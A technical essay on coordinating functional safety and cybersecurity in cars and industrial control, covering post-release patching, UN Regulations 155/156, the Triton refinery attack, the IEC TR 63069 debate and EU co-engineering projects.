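Safety engineers can finish most of their work on a car model before it goes on sale, but security engineers can't, because attackers keep learning while the cars are on the road. This difference matters most when a security patch is urgent but its safety verification takes weeks.

### Two clocks

The safety case for the steering is largely complete when production starts. Safety engineers reopen it if someone changes the design or if cars in use reveal a problem, as Honda's did with the loose magnet. Otherwise the argument still holds for the last car built, because the ways a torque sensor can fail stay much the same.

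Security work continues until support ends. Suppose a researcher publishes a working attack on the steering two years after launch. The security team rates the attack again on the same scale. Copying it takes up to a week (1 point) and proficient rather than expert skills (3 points). The knowledge is public, access is unlimited and standard equipment is enough, so the other three factors score 0. The total falls from 30 to 4, so feasibility rises from very low to high and the risk value rises from 2 to 5. If the carmaker had retained the original risk of 2, it now needs a countermeasure that the car's design didn't include.

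The ASIL stays at D, because a published attack doesn't change the severity, exposure or controllability ratings. But the safety case may be wrong. If it assumes that the gateway keeps forged messages away from the controller, the attack disproves that assumption even though no part has changed or failed. Carmakers should list the security assumptions in each safety case and reopen the case when one of them no longer holds.

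The two teams may also mean different things by the end of a product's life. *A Preliminary View on Automotive Cyber Security Management Systems* (Schmittner, Dobaj et al., 2020) distinguishes the lifecycle of a vehicle type, that of a system used in several types, and that of a single car. The same steering controller might be in one model that is still in production and another that was discontinued years ago, and a patch for it has to be safe in both.

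### From a report to a patch

For the published steering attack, the work could go as follows:

1. The carmaker monitors vulnerability databases, researchers' publications, suppliers' reports and data from its own cars, and finds the attack.
2. In triage, engineers identify the affected hardware and software versions and decide how urgent the problem is.
3. The security team analyses the attack path and gives it a new rating. It tells the safety team that the path leads to unrequested torque.
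4. The supplier writes a patch that makes the controller authenticate steering requests.
5. The safety team checks that the patch leaves the safety argument intact, for example that genuine requests still arrive in time.
6. The carmaker signs the patch and releases it.
7. Both teams record what they changed, which tests it passed and which cars have it.

*Practical Security and Privacy Threat Analysis in the Automotive Domain* (Vasenev, Stahl et al., 2019) describes the release of an update in more detail. The car's gateway regularly checks the carmaker's server for updates. When it finds one, it checks that the update is compatible and legitimate, and notifies the driver. The vulnerable software stays in place unless the driver agrees to the update. The gateway then downloads the update, verifies its signature, installs it over the CAN bus and reports the new version to the carmaker.

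The scenario leaves out how engineers develop the update, and it has no separate safety check between the patch and its release. A company that copies the scenario should add a safety check there.

Attackers can also target the update route. Vasenev and colleagues used a STRIDE tool to identify 136 threats, and had 255 after combining these with a UN list. In the extracts they published, the threats with the highest rating included a mechanic misconfiguring equipment and people not following security procedures. STRIDE doesn't cover such accidental errors, so safety engineers, who are used to looking for them, should help analyse the update route.

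Schmittner and colleagues propose a continuous loop in which failures and security incidents go into the same repository. Engineers pick the most urgent entry, improve the system, and run fault-injection and penetration tests before release. A shared repository makes sense because engineers can't tell from a report that "the wheel jerked" whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

### What the regulations and ISO 24089 require

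UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. Its current text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles, trailers, motorcycles and similar vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. It binds manufacturers in the EU and other places that apply it, but not in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

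A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to manage cyber risk. The certificate lasts at most three years. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, for which the authority checks documents and tests a vehicle.

After release, the manufacturer has to keep its risk assessment current and continually monitor cars on the road. When a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it reports what it found and confirms that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals too.

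The regulation gives ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of what an authority's assessors should know. The assessors should therefore be able to ask how a security patch affects safety, although the requirements for the management system don't mention this check.

*UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires manufacturers to record the purpose of every software update, the vehicle systems it may affect, and whether any of those systems are type-approved. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update will run safely and securely and has passed verification and validation. It must tell users what will change and how long installation will take. If installing an update while the car is moving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car during installation. A steering patch may also need a decision from the approval authority,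 since steering has its own UN regulation.

ISO 24089 (2023) is a voluntary standard for software update engineering. It sets requirements for the company, the project, the servers that send updates, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, published by the British approval authority VCA, calls it the closest applicable standard to UN Regulation 156. The UN's guidance on the regulation also refers to ISO 24089, so a carmaker can use the standard to organise its evidence. However, complying with it doesn't replace approval.

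### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new types of cars, buses and goods vehicles since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. According to VCA, it has applied to existing approvals for cars and vans built in small series since July 2026. Regulation 156 has applied to new types since 2022 and, since July 2026, to all new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send updates that affect approved characteristics.

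The clearest effect so far came before the 2024 deadline, when carmakers withdrew older models instead of redesigning them. DW reported that Volkswagen was ending European sales of the Up and the Transporter T6.1, and quoted the brand's chief, Thomas Schäfer, as saying a new electronic architecture "would simply be too expensive". S&P Global Mobility checked nine models named in press reports and attributed only five withdrawals to the regulation, all Porsches and Audis. That count is probably too low, since Volkswagen gave compliance costs as the reason for dropping the T6.1.

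Since then, much of the debate has been about who should enforce the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Germany reported a case in which assessment and enforcement were difficult because one authority had issued the management certificate and another the vehicle approval. In May 2026, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the same authority to issue both. Industry associations objected, according to the same website, because a certificate covers a manufacturer's whole organisation and manufacturers typically use several authorities. In September 2026 a UN working group was still reviewing the question.

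The five countries have the better argument about what happens after release. The authority that receives the yearly reports should be able to act on the approval of the cars they cover. If two authorities share the work, each may expect the other to respond to a bad report, much as a carmaker and its supplier can each expect the other to deal with an old component.

### How long support has to last

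Regulation 155 requires the management system to cover a vehicle type until none of its vehicles are in operation. ISO/SAE 21434 instead lets a company set an end to cybersecurity support, and the German carmakers' association (VDA) wants the UN to allow this too. Its *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025) argues that indefinite support is impossible in practice. Carmakers have to choose a car's hardware before they know what future attacks will require of it. Suppliers of tools and standard software support their products for a limited time, and scarce engineers would have to keep working with outdated tools.

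VDA proposes separate support periods for three categories of components: those that affect driving, those with online connections, and those whose online functions are optional. After support ends, the manufacturer would watch for problems only passively, as part of its general duty to monitor its products.

The point about hardware is convincing, since an old processor may be too slow for new protections. But the proposal could leave the steering exposed if support ended first for the cellular unit, which is the easiest route to the steering. UN guidance quoted by VDA mentions another option, disconnecting non-mandatory functions when support ends. A carmaker could permanently block steering requests from the cellular unit and keep the steering itself working.

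Even the existing duty may be hard to enforce. In May 2026, Germany asked what legal basis the UN rules have after production ends, and who looks after the cars if the manufacturer goes out of business (GlobalAutoRegs, *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*). Withdrawing approval of a discontinued model has little effect on its manufacturer. Withdrawing the manufacturer's management certificate is a stronger threat because it can affect models still on sale, but it has no effect if the company no longer exists.

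### When a patch needs weeks of verification

Suppose a million cars have the vulnerable steering, each drives 400 hours a year, and verifying the patch takes six weeks. The cars will drive about 46 million hours in those six weeks. At a target rate of ten dangerous failures per billion hours, the carmaker would expect about 0.5 dangerous hardware failures. One attacker with the published method could cause more than that in an afternoon. But if the carmaker hurries and the patch contains an error that appears in one car in 10,000, the error will affect 100 cars.

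Waiting and hurrying are both dangerous, so a carmaker needs ways to protect the cars during verification or to shorten the verification.

Temporary restrictions protect the cars in the meantime. The carmaker could suspend remote parking and have the gateway block every steering request from the cellular unit. With the Jeep, the cellular provider blocked the long-range route within days. A carmaker can't always switch off the whole cellular unit, because EU law requires new car models to have an automatic emergency call system. It should therefore build a narrower block and verify it before launch, so that imposing the restriction doesn't introduce an unverified change.

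The UN regulations allow this approach. Regulation 155 defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk, so a restriction can count as one even before a patch exists. Regulation 156 requires confirmation that an update has passed verification. A carmaker can therefore restrict the function within days and release the patch weeks later. If the restriction changes software in the car, it must also meet Regulation 156, which is another reason to prepare the restriction early.

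To shorten the verification, the safety and security teams can list likely security changes before release, such as replacing a key, blocking a sender or lengthening an authentication code, and work out which safety requirements each could affect. For example, they might establish that authentication can take up to 3 milliseconds without delaying the motor. If authentication takes 2 milliseconds with the patch, engineers can confirm that figure and run the tests they selected earlier. This saves little time if the patch is of a kind nobody expected.

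A modular safety case limits how much of the argument engineers have to revisit. The gateway module might include the claim that the gateway passes only listed messages, and the steering module would rely on that claim. If a patch changes how the gateway filters messages but the claim still holds, the steering module can stay as it is. Engineers still have to look for effects that the modules don't cover. For example, a slower filter might deliver every permitted message too late.

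Partitioning the software provides evidence for such an argument. The controller can run authentication and torque control in separate partitions, each with its own memory and guaranteed processing time. An error in new authentication code then can't overwrite the torque calculation or use up its processing time. The new code could still reject genuine requests, so the safety team has to test for that. Partitions need suitable hardware, which the carmaker has to choose years before the attack. A flaw in the mechanism that separates them would mean redoing the whole analysis.

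The restriction seems the most valuable of these preparations for the steering, because the carmaker doesn't have to predict the attack. It only has to know which function an attacker would want to misuse and whether drivers can do without it for a few weeks. Drivers can do without remote parking, but a self-driving car may have no comparable function to give up, so its maker would depend more on partitions and prepared analyses.

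Automation can speed up the security work. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it, and recommends generating threat models while the system runs. This would help the security team re-rate the steering attack sooner, but the safety team would still need time to test the patch.

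### Independent co-assurance

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, propose a way for safety and security teams to work separately but exchange information at planned points. They consider a single process for both unrealistic, partly because security teams are often small and can't attend as many meetings as safety teams.

The two teams build separate arguments with the same structure. They state requirements, break them down without losing their intent, show that the software meets them, and deal with hazards or vulnerabilities that the software introduces. The confidence they need depends on how much the software contributes to the risk. The teams also link their documents in a shared model, so when someone changes the entry for a vulnerability, the related hazard entries are updated too.

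Johnson and Kelly criticise earlier methods because it is unclear how a team could add new threat intelligence during operation without re-evaluating the whole system. They note that several major security patches can arrive before an analysis is finished. Their own proposal should also be judged on whether a team can update the analysis without redoing all of it, and quickly enough to keep up with patches.

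It would probably handle the published steering attack well. The entry for the gateway's weakness would already link to the forged command, unrequested torque and the safety claims that rely on the gateway. When the security team changed the rating, the safety team would know to check only those claims.

An attack by an unknown route would be harder to handle. If an intruder reached the steering through the radio that receives tyre-pressure readings, and neither team had connected the two, the model would contain no link to follow and engineers would have to find the affected hazards themselves. The links also don't shorten the tests of the finished patch. Johnson and Kelly present the framework as a candidate solution and describe expected benefits, not trial results, so how much time it saves is unknown.

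The timing of the exchanges also needs work, because the framework plans them during development but attackers can publish at any time. A carmaker could require the teams to meet within two days whenever an attack that could cause a hazard rated ASIL C or D rises by a level in feasibility. The steering attack would trigger such a meeting, since its feasibility rises from very low to high.

The two teams also need to agree in advance on who may know about an unpatched flaw. Johnson and Kelly note that safety engineers value openness while security engineers may rely on secrecy, and that a published safety argument can show attackers where a system is weak. Their framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share. In the steering case, the security team could keep the working attack code to itself, but it has to tell the safety engineers at once that they can no longer rely on the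 gateway.

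## IEC TR 63069 and the security environment in industrial control

A refinery or chemical plant usually has two electronic systems, a control system that keeps the process running and a safety system that shuts it down if it passes a limit. For example, if the pressure in a vessel must stay below 20 bar, the safety system closes the feed valve when the sensors read more than that, whatever the control system or the operators are doing. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that reducing the risk of a major accident may depend on such safety systems working correctly, and that they range from simple logic to complex programmable controllers.

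Anyone who can reach a programmable controller may be able to change its program. Plants traditionally kept the safety system separate from other networks to prevent this, but in 2017 attackers reached one plant's safety system.

### The Triton attack

A US indictment unsealed in 2022 alleges that hackers broke into a refinery between May and September 2017 and used malware called Triton against its safety system, made by Schneider Electric. It accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry, and unnamed others (Fortune, 2022). The indictment does not name the refinery, but the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy notes that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea.

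A 2022 FBI notice describes Triton as malware designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. It altered the firmware in the safety controllers' memory. The US Justice Department, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, said this gave the attackers the ability to damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby. They did neither, because the attack twice triggered an emergency shutdown.

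The shutdowns prevented a disaster, but the attackers had already tampered with the refinery's last automatic barrier. Dark Reading reports that the indictment shows how intruders can get from a company's office network into its control systems. The FBI warned in 2022 that the Russian institute was still targeting the energy sector.

Disabling a safety system greatly increases the risk of an accident. Suppose the vessel's pressure passes its limit once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. The plant can then expect an accident about once in 10,000 years. If intruders have disabled the safety system, it can expect one within about ten years. Intruders who also control the process can cause one sooner by raising the pressure themselves.

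### What IEC TR 63069 recommends

IEC's committee for industrial automation was concerned that security incidents could affect safety functions as plants became more connected. It wanted to know whether companies should manage safety and security together or separately. It responded with *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a 30-page technical report known as IEC TR 63069. The report explains how to apply the safety standard IEC 61508 and the security standard IEC 62443 to the same system. Because it is a technical report, it contains recommendations but no requirements.

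TR 63069 treats safety and security as separate but connected domains. The "safety domain" consists of the activities that assigned people carry out under IEC 61508 and the results of those activities. The "security domain" is the equivalent under IEC 62443. Three guiding principles govern how the domains affect each other. *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (Hunter, 2019) explains these principles using a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains into each other's path. Hunter belonged to the working group behind TR 63069, but the paper gives his own views.

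- Protect the safety functions. Security measures should keep attackers from interfering with the interlocking, and engineers should evaluate its safety functions "based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures".
- Protect the security measures. Safety work can accidentally open a way in, for example if an attacker obtains an emergency password, or if engineers delay a security patch to keep the interlocking stable.
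- Keep the two compatible. A faulty update to the security software could block the interlocking, an expired certificate could lock out its operators, and a penetration test on the live system could set it off.

TR 63069's lifecycle advice runs from first concept to maintenance and encourages the safety and security teams to work together early, according to the overview of the European edition, CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020). Each team does its own risk assessment. Both assessments then feed into a higher-level one, and the teams analyse trade-offs where their measures conflict. TR 63069 also advises companies to prepare for security incidents. Hunter considers fully integrated risk management desirable but impractical, which is why the guidance recommends interaction between two processes instead.

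### Zones and security levels

The security team follows IEC 62443. Under part 3-2 of that series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the team defines the system and divides it into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication links between zones. The team assesses the risk for each zone and conduit, sets a target security level for each and documents the requirements. The German engineering association VDMA describes a typical plant as having an enterprise network, an industrial network and a buffer between them. The vessel's safety system would normally get its own zone within the industrial network.

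The four security levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand:

| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, the same specialised knowledge and strong motivation |

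A refinery that takes Triton seriously would need security level 3 or 4 for its safety system. These levels describe resistance to attack, as does the targeted attack feasibility proposed for cars, but not a CAL. They don't translate into safety integrity levels (SILs), the industrial counterpart of ASILs. Hunter points out that nobody can establish how effective security measures are with the certainty engineers expect of a safety function.

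### How the security environment works

TR 63069 defines a security environment as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". It includes measures at the perimeter, for communication between the units inside, and at the units themselves. It is not the same as a zone, and it can contain several layers of defence.

In *IEC TR 63069* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bernard Ladkin of Bielefeld University reduces the procedure to four steps. For the pressure vessel, they could look like this:

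1. Security engineers analyse the threats to the safety system, such as an intruder in the office network or an infected maintenance laptop. They write security requirements and choose measures to meet them. These might be a separate zone, a one-way link that lets readings out but no commands in, and authentication for anyone who reprograms the controller.
2. Together, these measures define the security environment.
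3. Safety engineers do their hazard analysis on the assumption that the environment is secure. They consider failed sensors, stuck valves and messages garbled by electrical noise, but not forged messages.
4. They develop the safety system as usual from the results.

With this division, safety engineers don't automatically have to revisit the hazard analysis when a new attack appears. But their safety argument then depends on claims that somebody else has to keep true, such as "no device outside the zone can send a command to the safety controller". As with a car's safety case, the safety engineers should list these claims.

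### OPC UA Safety

Some product standards already rely on a security environment. OPC UA Safety, a specification from the industry body OPC Foundation for exchanging safety data between machines, covers only functional safety and includes no measures against attacks. Users need an appropriate security environment and a threat and risk analysis of the final application under IEC 62443. The specification can't be applied meaningfully unless the risk of attack has been reduced enough. Compliance tests also leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying communication technology provides enough of it.

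The OPC Foundation can't know who might attack a particular plant, so it can reasonably leave the threat analysis to whoever builds the plant. But a buyer may mistake a certificate of compliance for evidence that the product resists forged messages. If the vessel's shutdown command travels over such a link, the plant's builder has to confirm that someone has switched on and configured the security features that the compliance tests assumed.

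### Ladkin's critique

Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, mainly objects that the notion of a security environment is too strong and that the accompanying security risk analysis is incomplete. He had developed both objections in posts to the mailing list while IEC was preparing TR 63069 for publication.

The notion is too strong because the definition lets safety engineers assume that the security measures are effective, not just that somebody has tried to stop attacks. Replying in the same discussion, Martyn Thomas (2019) read this as an environment with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. He agreed that everyone would want one, but objected that the definition doesn't help anyone to build it or to prove that they have it. His later *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020) calls TR 63069 "misleading". Ladkin asked the list whether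 anyone knew of a civilian safety system with such an impenetrable environment, since standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art.

A hazard analysis that assumes perfect security assumes that intruders never disable the vessel's safety system. If they kept it disabled for 1% of the time, or less than four days a year, the probability that it fails when needed would rise from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the plant could expect an accident about every 900 years instead of every 10,000. To keep attacks from doubling the accident rate, the security team would have to hold the disabled time below about nine hours a year. By comparison, the Triton indictment covers a campaign of several months.

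Ladkin objects that TR 63069 doesn't call for anyone to check the risk analysis for completeness. If the security engineers overlook a threat, they choose no measure against it, and the safety engineers then assume that it can't happen. He prefers a definition from ETSI, a European standards body, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and attackers. Safety engineers can see from such a list that they have no protection against anything missing from it. Analysts can also try to prove that the measures are sufficient against the listed threats, although Ladkin concedes that this is hard.

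*"Protected" Environments* (Ladkin, 2018) gives the example of a plant with its control computer in one building and its turbines or generators in another, to limit the damage if a machine destroys itself. Cables carry sensor readings and commands between the buildings, possibly through a repeater or two. If the engineers who design this link assume that everything they deal with is secure, they may include a checksum against transmission errors but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept and change the messages.

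Defenders of TR 63069 could answer that a competent threat analysis would have included this employee. TR 63069 defines an "inside attack" as one by somebody who is authorised to use the system but misuses it, and its security environment includes measures for communication between units. The example therefore supports the objection about completeness better than it supports the claim that the concept can't work. The mistake could happen in practice because the engineers who design the link know about the repeaters, but those responsible for security may know only that both buildings have locks and guards.

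Other criticisms are less convincing. Squair (2019) asked how security engineers would know which of their measures harm safety if safety engineers can ignore security. In a later message, Ladkin added that complete separation leaves no place to compare and resolve contradictory requirements. That is a good argument against complete separation, but TR 63069 doesn't separate safety and security completely, since its third principle and its trade-off analysis both address such conflicts.

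Ladkin also found the terminology poor, which is a weakness in a document meant to help two professions understand each other. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) reports that a table of terms with multiple definitions lists 12 terms, but six of them have only one definition. By Ladkin's count, the two standards define about 60 terms in more than one way, and the definitions differ moderately or significantly for about half of them.

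### The case for the assumption

The best reply came from David Mentré and Hunter in June 2019. Mentré asked how anyone could build a safe networked interlocking without assuming effective security. An attacker who can overwrite the interlocking's software can make it do anything, including cause a collision, and no safety engineering inside the device can prevent that.

Hunter also argued from fault trees. If engineers can't establish the probability that an element fails dangerously, they should assume that it will fail and rely on other elements. Nobody can predict how often attackers will succeed, so engineers who don't assume effective security would have to assign a successful attack a probability of 1. They could then take no credit for the vessel's safety system or any other that an attacker can reach. Hunter admitted that the first principle could have been worded better. On his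 reading, safety engineers may rely on the assumption only after security experts have minimised the risk to the safety system and verified their measures against the worst possible failure.

Ladkin answered that some of Hunter's colleagues in the working group meant the principle literally, and believed that safety and security evaluations should be completely separate. He also rejected the railway example, because a company can put a fence around a chemical reactor but not around a rail network. In his view, engineers can analyse accidental and deliberate malfunctions of electronics in much the same way, since fault trees without probabilities and attack trees are essentially the same technique. The difficulty is that the two fields define risk differently.

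This disagreement goes back to the drafting of TR 63069. In a message that Ladkin (2018) forwarded to the list, Bertrand Ricque of the aerospace company Safran describes two camps. The first treats attacks like any other cause of dangerous failure, so they belong in the hazard analysis and may raise a system's SIL. The second considers this far too expensive and complex, and wants a security environment so that safety requirements stay almost unchanged. Supporters of the second view come mainly from machinery and manufacturing, and to some extent from the process industries. Ricque finds their position understandable because they can often put safety functions on separate, dedicated hardware. Squair (2018) also suggests that a defended perimeter may be the only practical way to protect the 20- to 30-year-old control systems in many plants.

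Mentré and Hunter are right that safety engineers need some assumption about security, and Ladkin is right that it shouldn't be unconditional. An assumption tied to listed threats would address most of both arguments. The safety engineers at the plant could assume that the one-way link works, and then ask what would happen if it failed. If an intruder could then disable the shutdown completely, a simple mechanical relief valve, which has no software to attack, may be worth its cost. Developers of frontier AI face the same choice when they assume that a test environment is sealed.

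### Machinery and IEC TS 63074

Makers of industrial machines have their own document, IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification that replaces a 2019 technical report. It covers safety-related control systems, such as one that stops a press when a worker reaches into it, and identifies which parts of IEC 62443 matter for keeping the machine safe.

TS 63074 is narrower than TR 63069. It covers only security problems that affect safety, and it doesn't try to organise the whole relationship between the two fields. It is also more concrete, going through IEC 62443's basic types of requirement, such as authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow, and showing how each could influence the safety control system. For example, a limit on data flow could keep a virus away from the press, but if badly configured, it might delay the stop signal. There is separate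 guidance on wireless links, remote access and portable devices.

Two annexes deal with problems that a fixed security environment handles badly. One lists events that should trigger a new security risk assessment, and the other shows how information should pass between the device supplier, the machine's manufacturer, the integrator and the user. Both make a factory less likely to keep relying on a security measure that no longer works.

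The specification covers intentional attacks but excludes deliberate changes to hardware, such as rewiring or swapping components. In Ladkin's example, it would cover an employee who plugs a laptop into the repeater, but not one who replaces the repeater with a modified unit. The factory needs locks, inspections or authenticated messages to guard against such a replacement.

### Revisions as of 2026

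TR 63069 is still in its first edition. IEC had promised to leave it unchanged until 2026, and CENELEC confirmed the European edition in February 2026. DIN's *Framework for safety and security* describes a project, begun in April 2025, to replace the report with a technical specification that contains requirements as well as recommendations. The new specification could require a check of the threat analysis. IEC withdrew another source of guidance for companies, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), in January 2025.

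The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to AI. According to the 2025 IEC draft, the standard covers one class of AI software directly and a second class only together with additional requirements from another document.

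The two camps disagreed over this edition as well. Ladkin proposed that engineers should have to consider security vulnerabilities during the hazard analysis, write requirements that address them and make sure that the system meets those requirements. A rival proposal would have excluded security from the hazard analysis. The 2025 draft is closer to Ladkin's position on the hazard analysis, because it requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis. But it sets binding security requirements only for that phase, and it doesn't cover the precautions that keep intruders out. IEC refers readers of the new edition to TR 63069 for coordination between safety and security.

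Engineers who follow both documents therefore have to consider attacks in the hazard analysis and then evaluate the safety functions as if the security measures were effective. They can do both by using the hazard analysis to record what the security environment has to prevent. For the vessel, the analysis would list "intruder disables the shutdown" as a cause of overpressure and name the one-way link as the measure against that attack.

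## What industry has adopted

Carmakers have adopted ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. There is much less evidence that companies use the joint methods researchers have developed, or that their safety and cybersecurity teams go beyond the contact that both standards require.

### Many methods, few trials

Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos (2020), in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, compared 68 methods for joint safety and security work, most of them proposed after 2013. They took most from six earlier reviews and found nine more in research databases. Only one of the six reviews was systematic, and it shared just seven methods with the other five combined. Even reviewers of the field were looking at largely different methods, so a carmaker's engineers can hardly be expected to know what is available.

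Of the 68 methods, 49 don't address conflicts between safety and security, 41 have no software tool, and only 20 draw on standards. Each gap makes a method harder to use in a company. A carmaker has to show that it complies with two standards, so a method that ignores both adds work without replacing any. The number for standards is low partly because the survey appeared 16 months before ISO/SAE 21434. The lack of tools surprised Kavallieratos and colleagues, since these methods are meant for complex real systems. They also found that few of the papers reported any validation.

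Kolb and colleagues compared 14 model-based techniques and listed the size of the examples used to demonstrate them. The largest tree had 24 gates, and several examples had fewer than ten gates or components. A car's connected steering alone can involve five components: a torque sensor, a steering controller, a motor, a gateway and a cellular unit. There are large case studies of safety and of security separately, so system size hasn't prevented either analysis on its own. Kavallieratos and colleagues counted 37 of their 68 methods as scalable, but if the examples in Kolb's comparison are typical, that judgement is based more on how the methods are designed than on experience with large systems.

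Newer methods still get short trials. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents a tool chain for combining safety and security models, which its developers evaluated through experiments and a two-hour workshop where experts gave their opinions. The experts all had at least three years of experience in safety modelling, but their background in security was weaker. Such a workshop can show whether a method makes sense to safety engineers, but not whether a project team would still be using it a year later.

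### What five European projects built

From 2012 the EU and national governments paid companies and universities to develop joint methods together.

The SESAMO project ran from May 2012 to April 2015 with 20 partners, according to *SESAMO*, a page from ARTEMIS-IA, the industry association behind the funding programme. *Security and Safety Modelling* (Stroud and Strigini, 2014) puts the total cost at €12 million and the effort at 1,100 person-months. The EU contributed about €2 million. The Centre for Software Reliability's *SESAMO* puts the total funding at €5.1 million, which probably includes national grants. If so, the partners paid more than half of the cost. The project's plans, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS, included building blocks for safe and secure systems, procedures for integrated analysis, and a method for reducing the dependencies between safety and security mechanisms.

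The MERgE project, led by the French defence and electronics company Thales, ran from December 2012 to March 2016. ITEA's *MERgE* lists 17 partners in Belgium, Finland and France. The partners developed design tools that cover both safety and security. They also produced 166 pages of recommendations, which include Paul's review of joint methods.

In 2015, Amorim and colleagues, who worked on EMC², listed five reasons why safety and security engineering were hard to join. Three were the difficulty of measuring the likelihood of an attack, the mixed effects of mass-produced components and the need for security updates after release. The other two were differences in attitude. Safety engineers can make the user part of the protection, while security engineers distrust the user. Companies have to reduce an unacceptable safety risk whatever it costs, but they usually treat spending on security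 as a business decision. This last difference has become smaller for carmakers because regulators now demand a minimum of cybersecurity.

One idea in EMC² was a conditional certificate that systems evaluate when they connect to each other. For example, a truck in a platoon might guarantee a safe distance only if the truck ahead guarantees that its speed messages are authentic. Without that guarantee, the follower has to keep a larger gap or leave the platoon. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, of the Austrian Institute of Technology, report that they developed their co-engineering methods further in EMC² and demonstrated them on a control system for a hybrid car's powertrain.

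AMASS was larger than SESAMO. It ran from April 2016 to March 2019 and cost €20.3 million, of which the EU paid €6.2 million (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 3*). It had 29 partners (ARTEMIS-IA, *AMASS*), including Schneider Electric, Infineon, Thales and Honeywell (UC3M, *AMASS*). The partners built a software platform for managing safety and security evidence and hoped it would become the "de-facto" platform for all of Europe.

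Bramberger, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems*, used part of the platform to create one development process from ISO 26262 and SAE J3061. It works in four steps:

1. Process designers model every activity that either document could call for at any level of risk.
2. Engineers run a HARA and a TARA side by side, which gives an ASIL and a security risk level.
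3. The software removes the activities that these two levels don't need, and checks that the remaining process still complies with the standards.
4. The company adds its own requirements.

This would save a carmaker from designing a new process for every component. A steering controller rated ASIL D would keep nearly all the safety activities, while an interior light would keep few. However, Bramberger and colleagues tried it on a fleet of model cars, so the trial can't show how well the approach would work with a carmaker's suppliers, deadlines and existing tools.

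The AQUAS project started in 2017 and studied interaction points between safety and security teams. The second edition of ISO 26262 was about to introduce such points. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, the project covered air traffic management, medical devices, rail carriages, industrial drives and space electronics. Its partners extended the safety case to include security and the effects on performance. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe AQUAS as the work closest to their TOMSAC method.

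### What reached standards, tools and companies

The clearest results are in standards. Schmittner and colleagues write that AIT belonged to the task group that developed the optional annex of ISO 26262 on interaction with cybersecurity. AIT also worked on EMC² and AMASS, so some of the same people did the research and helped write the standard. It is harder to trace specific wording in the standard to a particular project.

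SESAMO is similarly linked to PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018 for managing security risks that could make connected vehicles unsafe. Robin Bloomfield, one of SESAMO's investigators, wrote it with others from his company. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues trace the code to Bloomfield's earlier work on security-informed safety, which began to appear in 2013, while SESAMO was running. The project may have contributed to the code, but Bloomfield might have written it anyway.

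ITEA counts nine standardisation activities for MERgE, including some related to ISO 26262. This is the project's own count, and attending a committee meeting could be enough to qualify as an activity.

Two tools can be traced. AMASS placed its software in OpenCert, an open-source project, so any company can try it. CORDIS's *Architecture-driven, Multi-concern and Seamless Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that the project created a "self-sustainable community" around the platform. But in Eclipse Foundation's *AMASS*, an article on the project's final achievements, the developers were still calling for users to extend that community. Many open-source projects make such calls, but the de facto platform for Europe should have had plenty of users to cite. The other tool is MERgE's Safety Architect, which ITEA's *Exploitable Results by Third Parties* lists as a licensed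 program that produces safety trees, security trees and combined trees. The listing covers only features and licence terms, not the number of licences sold, which would be good evidence of adoption.

Claims about use inside companies are the weakest. ITEA reports that Thales, Melexis, Pohto and nSense took up several MERgE techniques, but all four were partners in the project, so this doesn't show that any outside company found the techniques worth adopting. BMW commissioned its own method. Fraunhofer IEM's *Analysis of the interaction between security and safety measures* describes how researchers interviewed BMW experts and built a prototype that calculates critical error paths and dangerous combinations of attacks from models of the car's architecture and requirements. A prototype built for one carmaker is more likely to be used than a general method, but the paper reports no use in production.

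SESAMO and AMASS together cost about €32 million. Judging by what can be traced, such projects have influenced industry more through participants who later wrote standards than through the methods and tools the projects produced.

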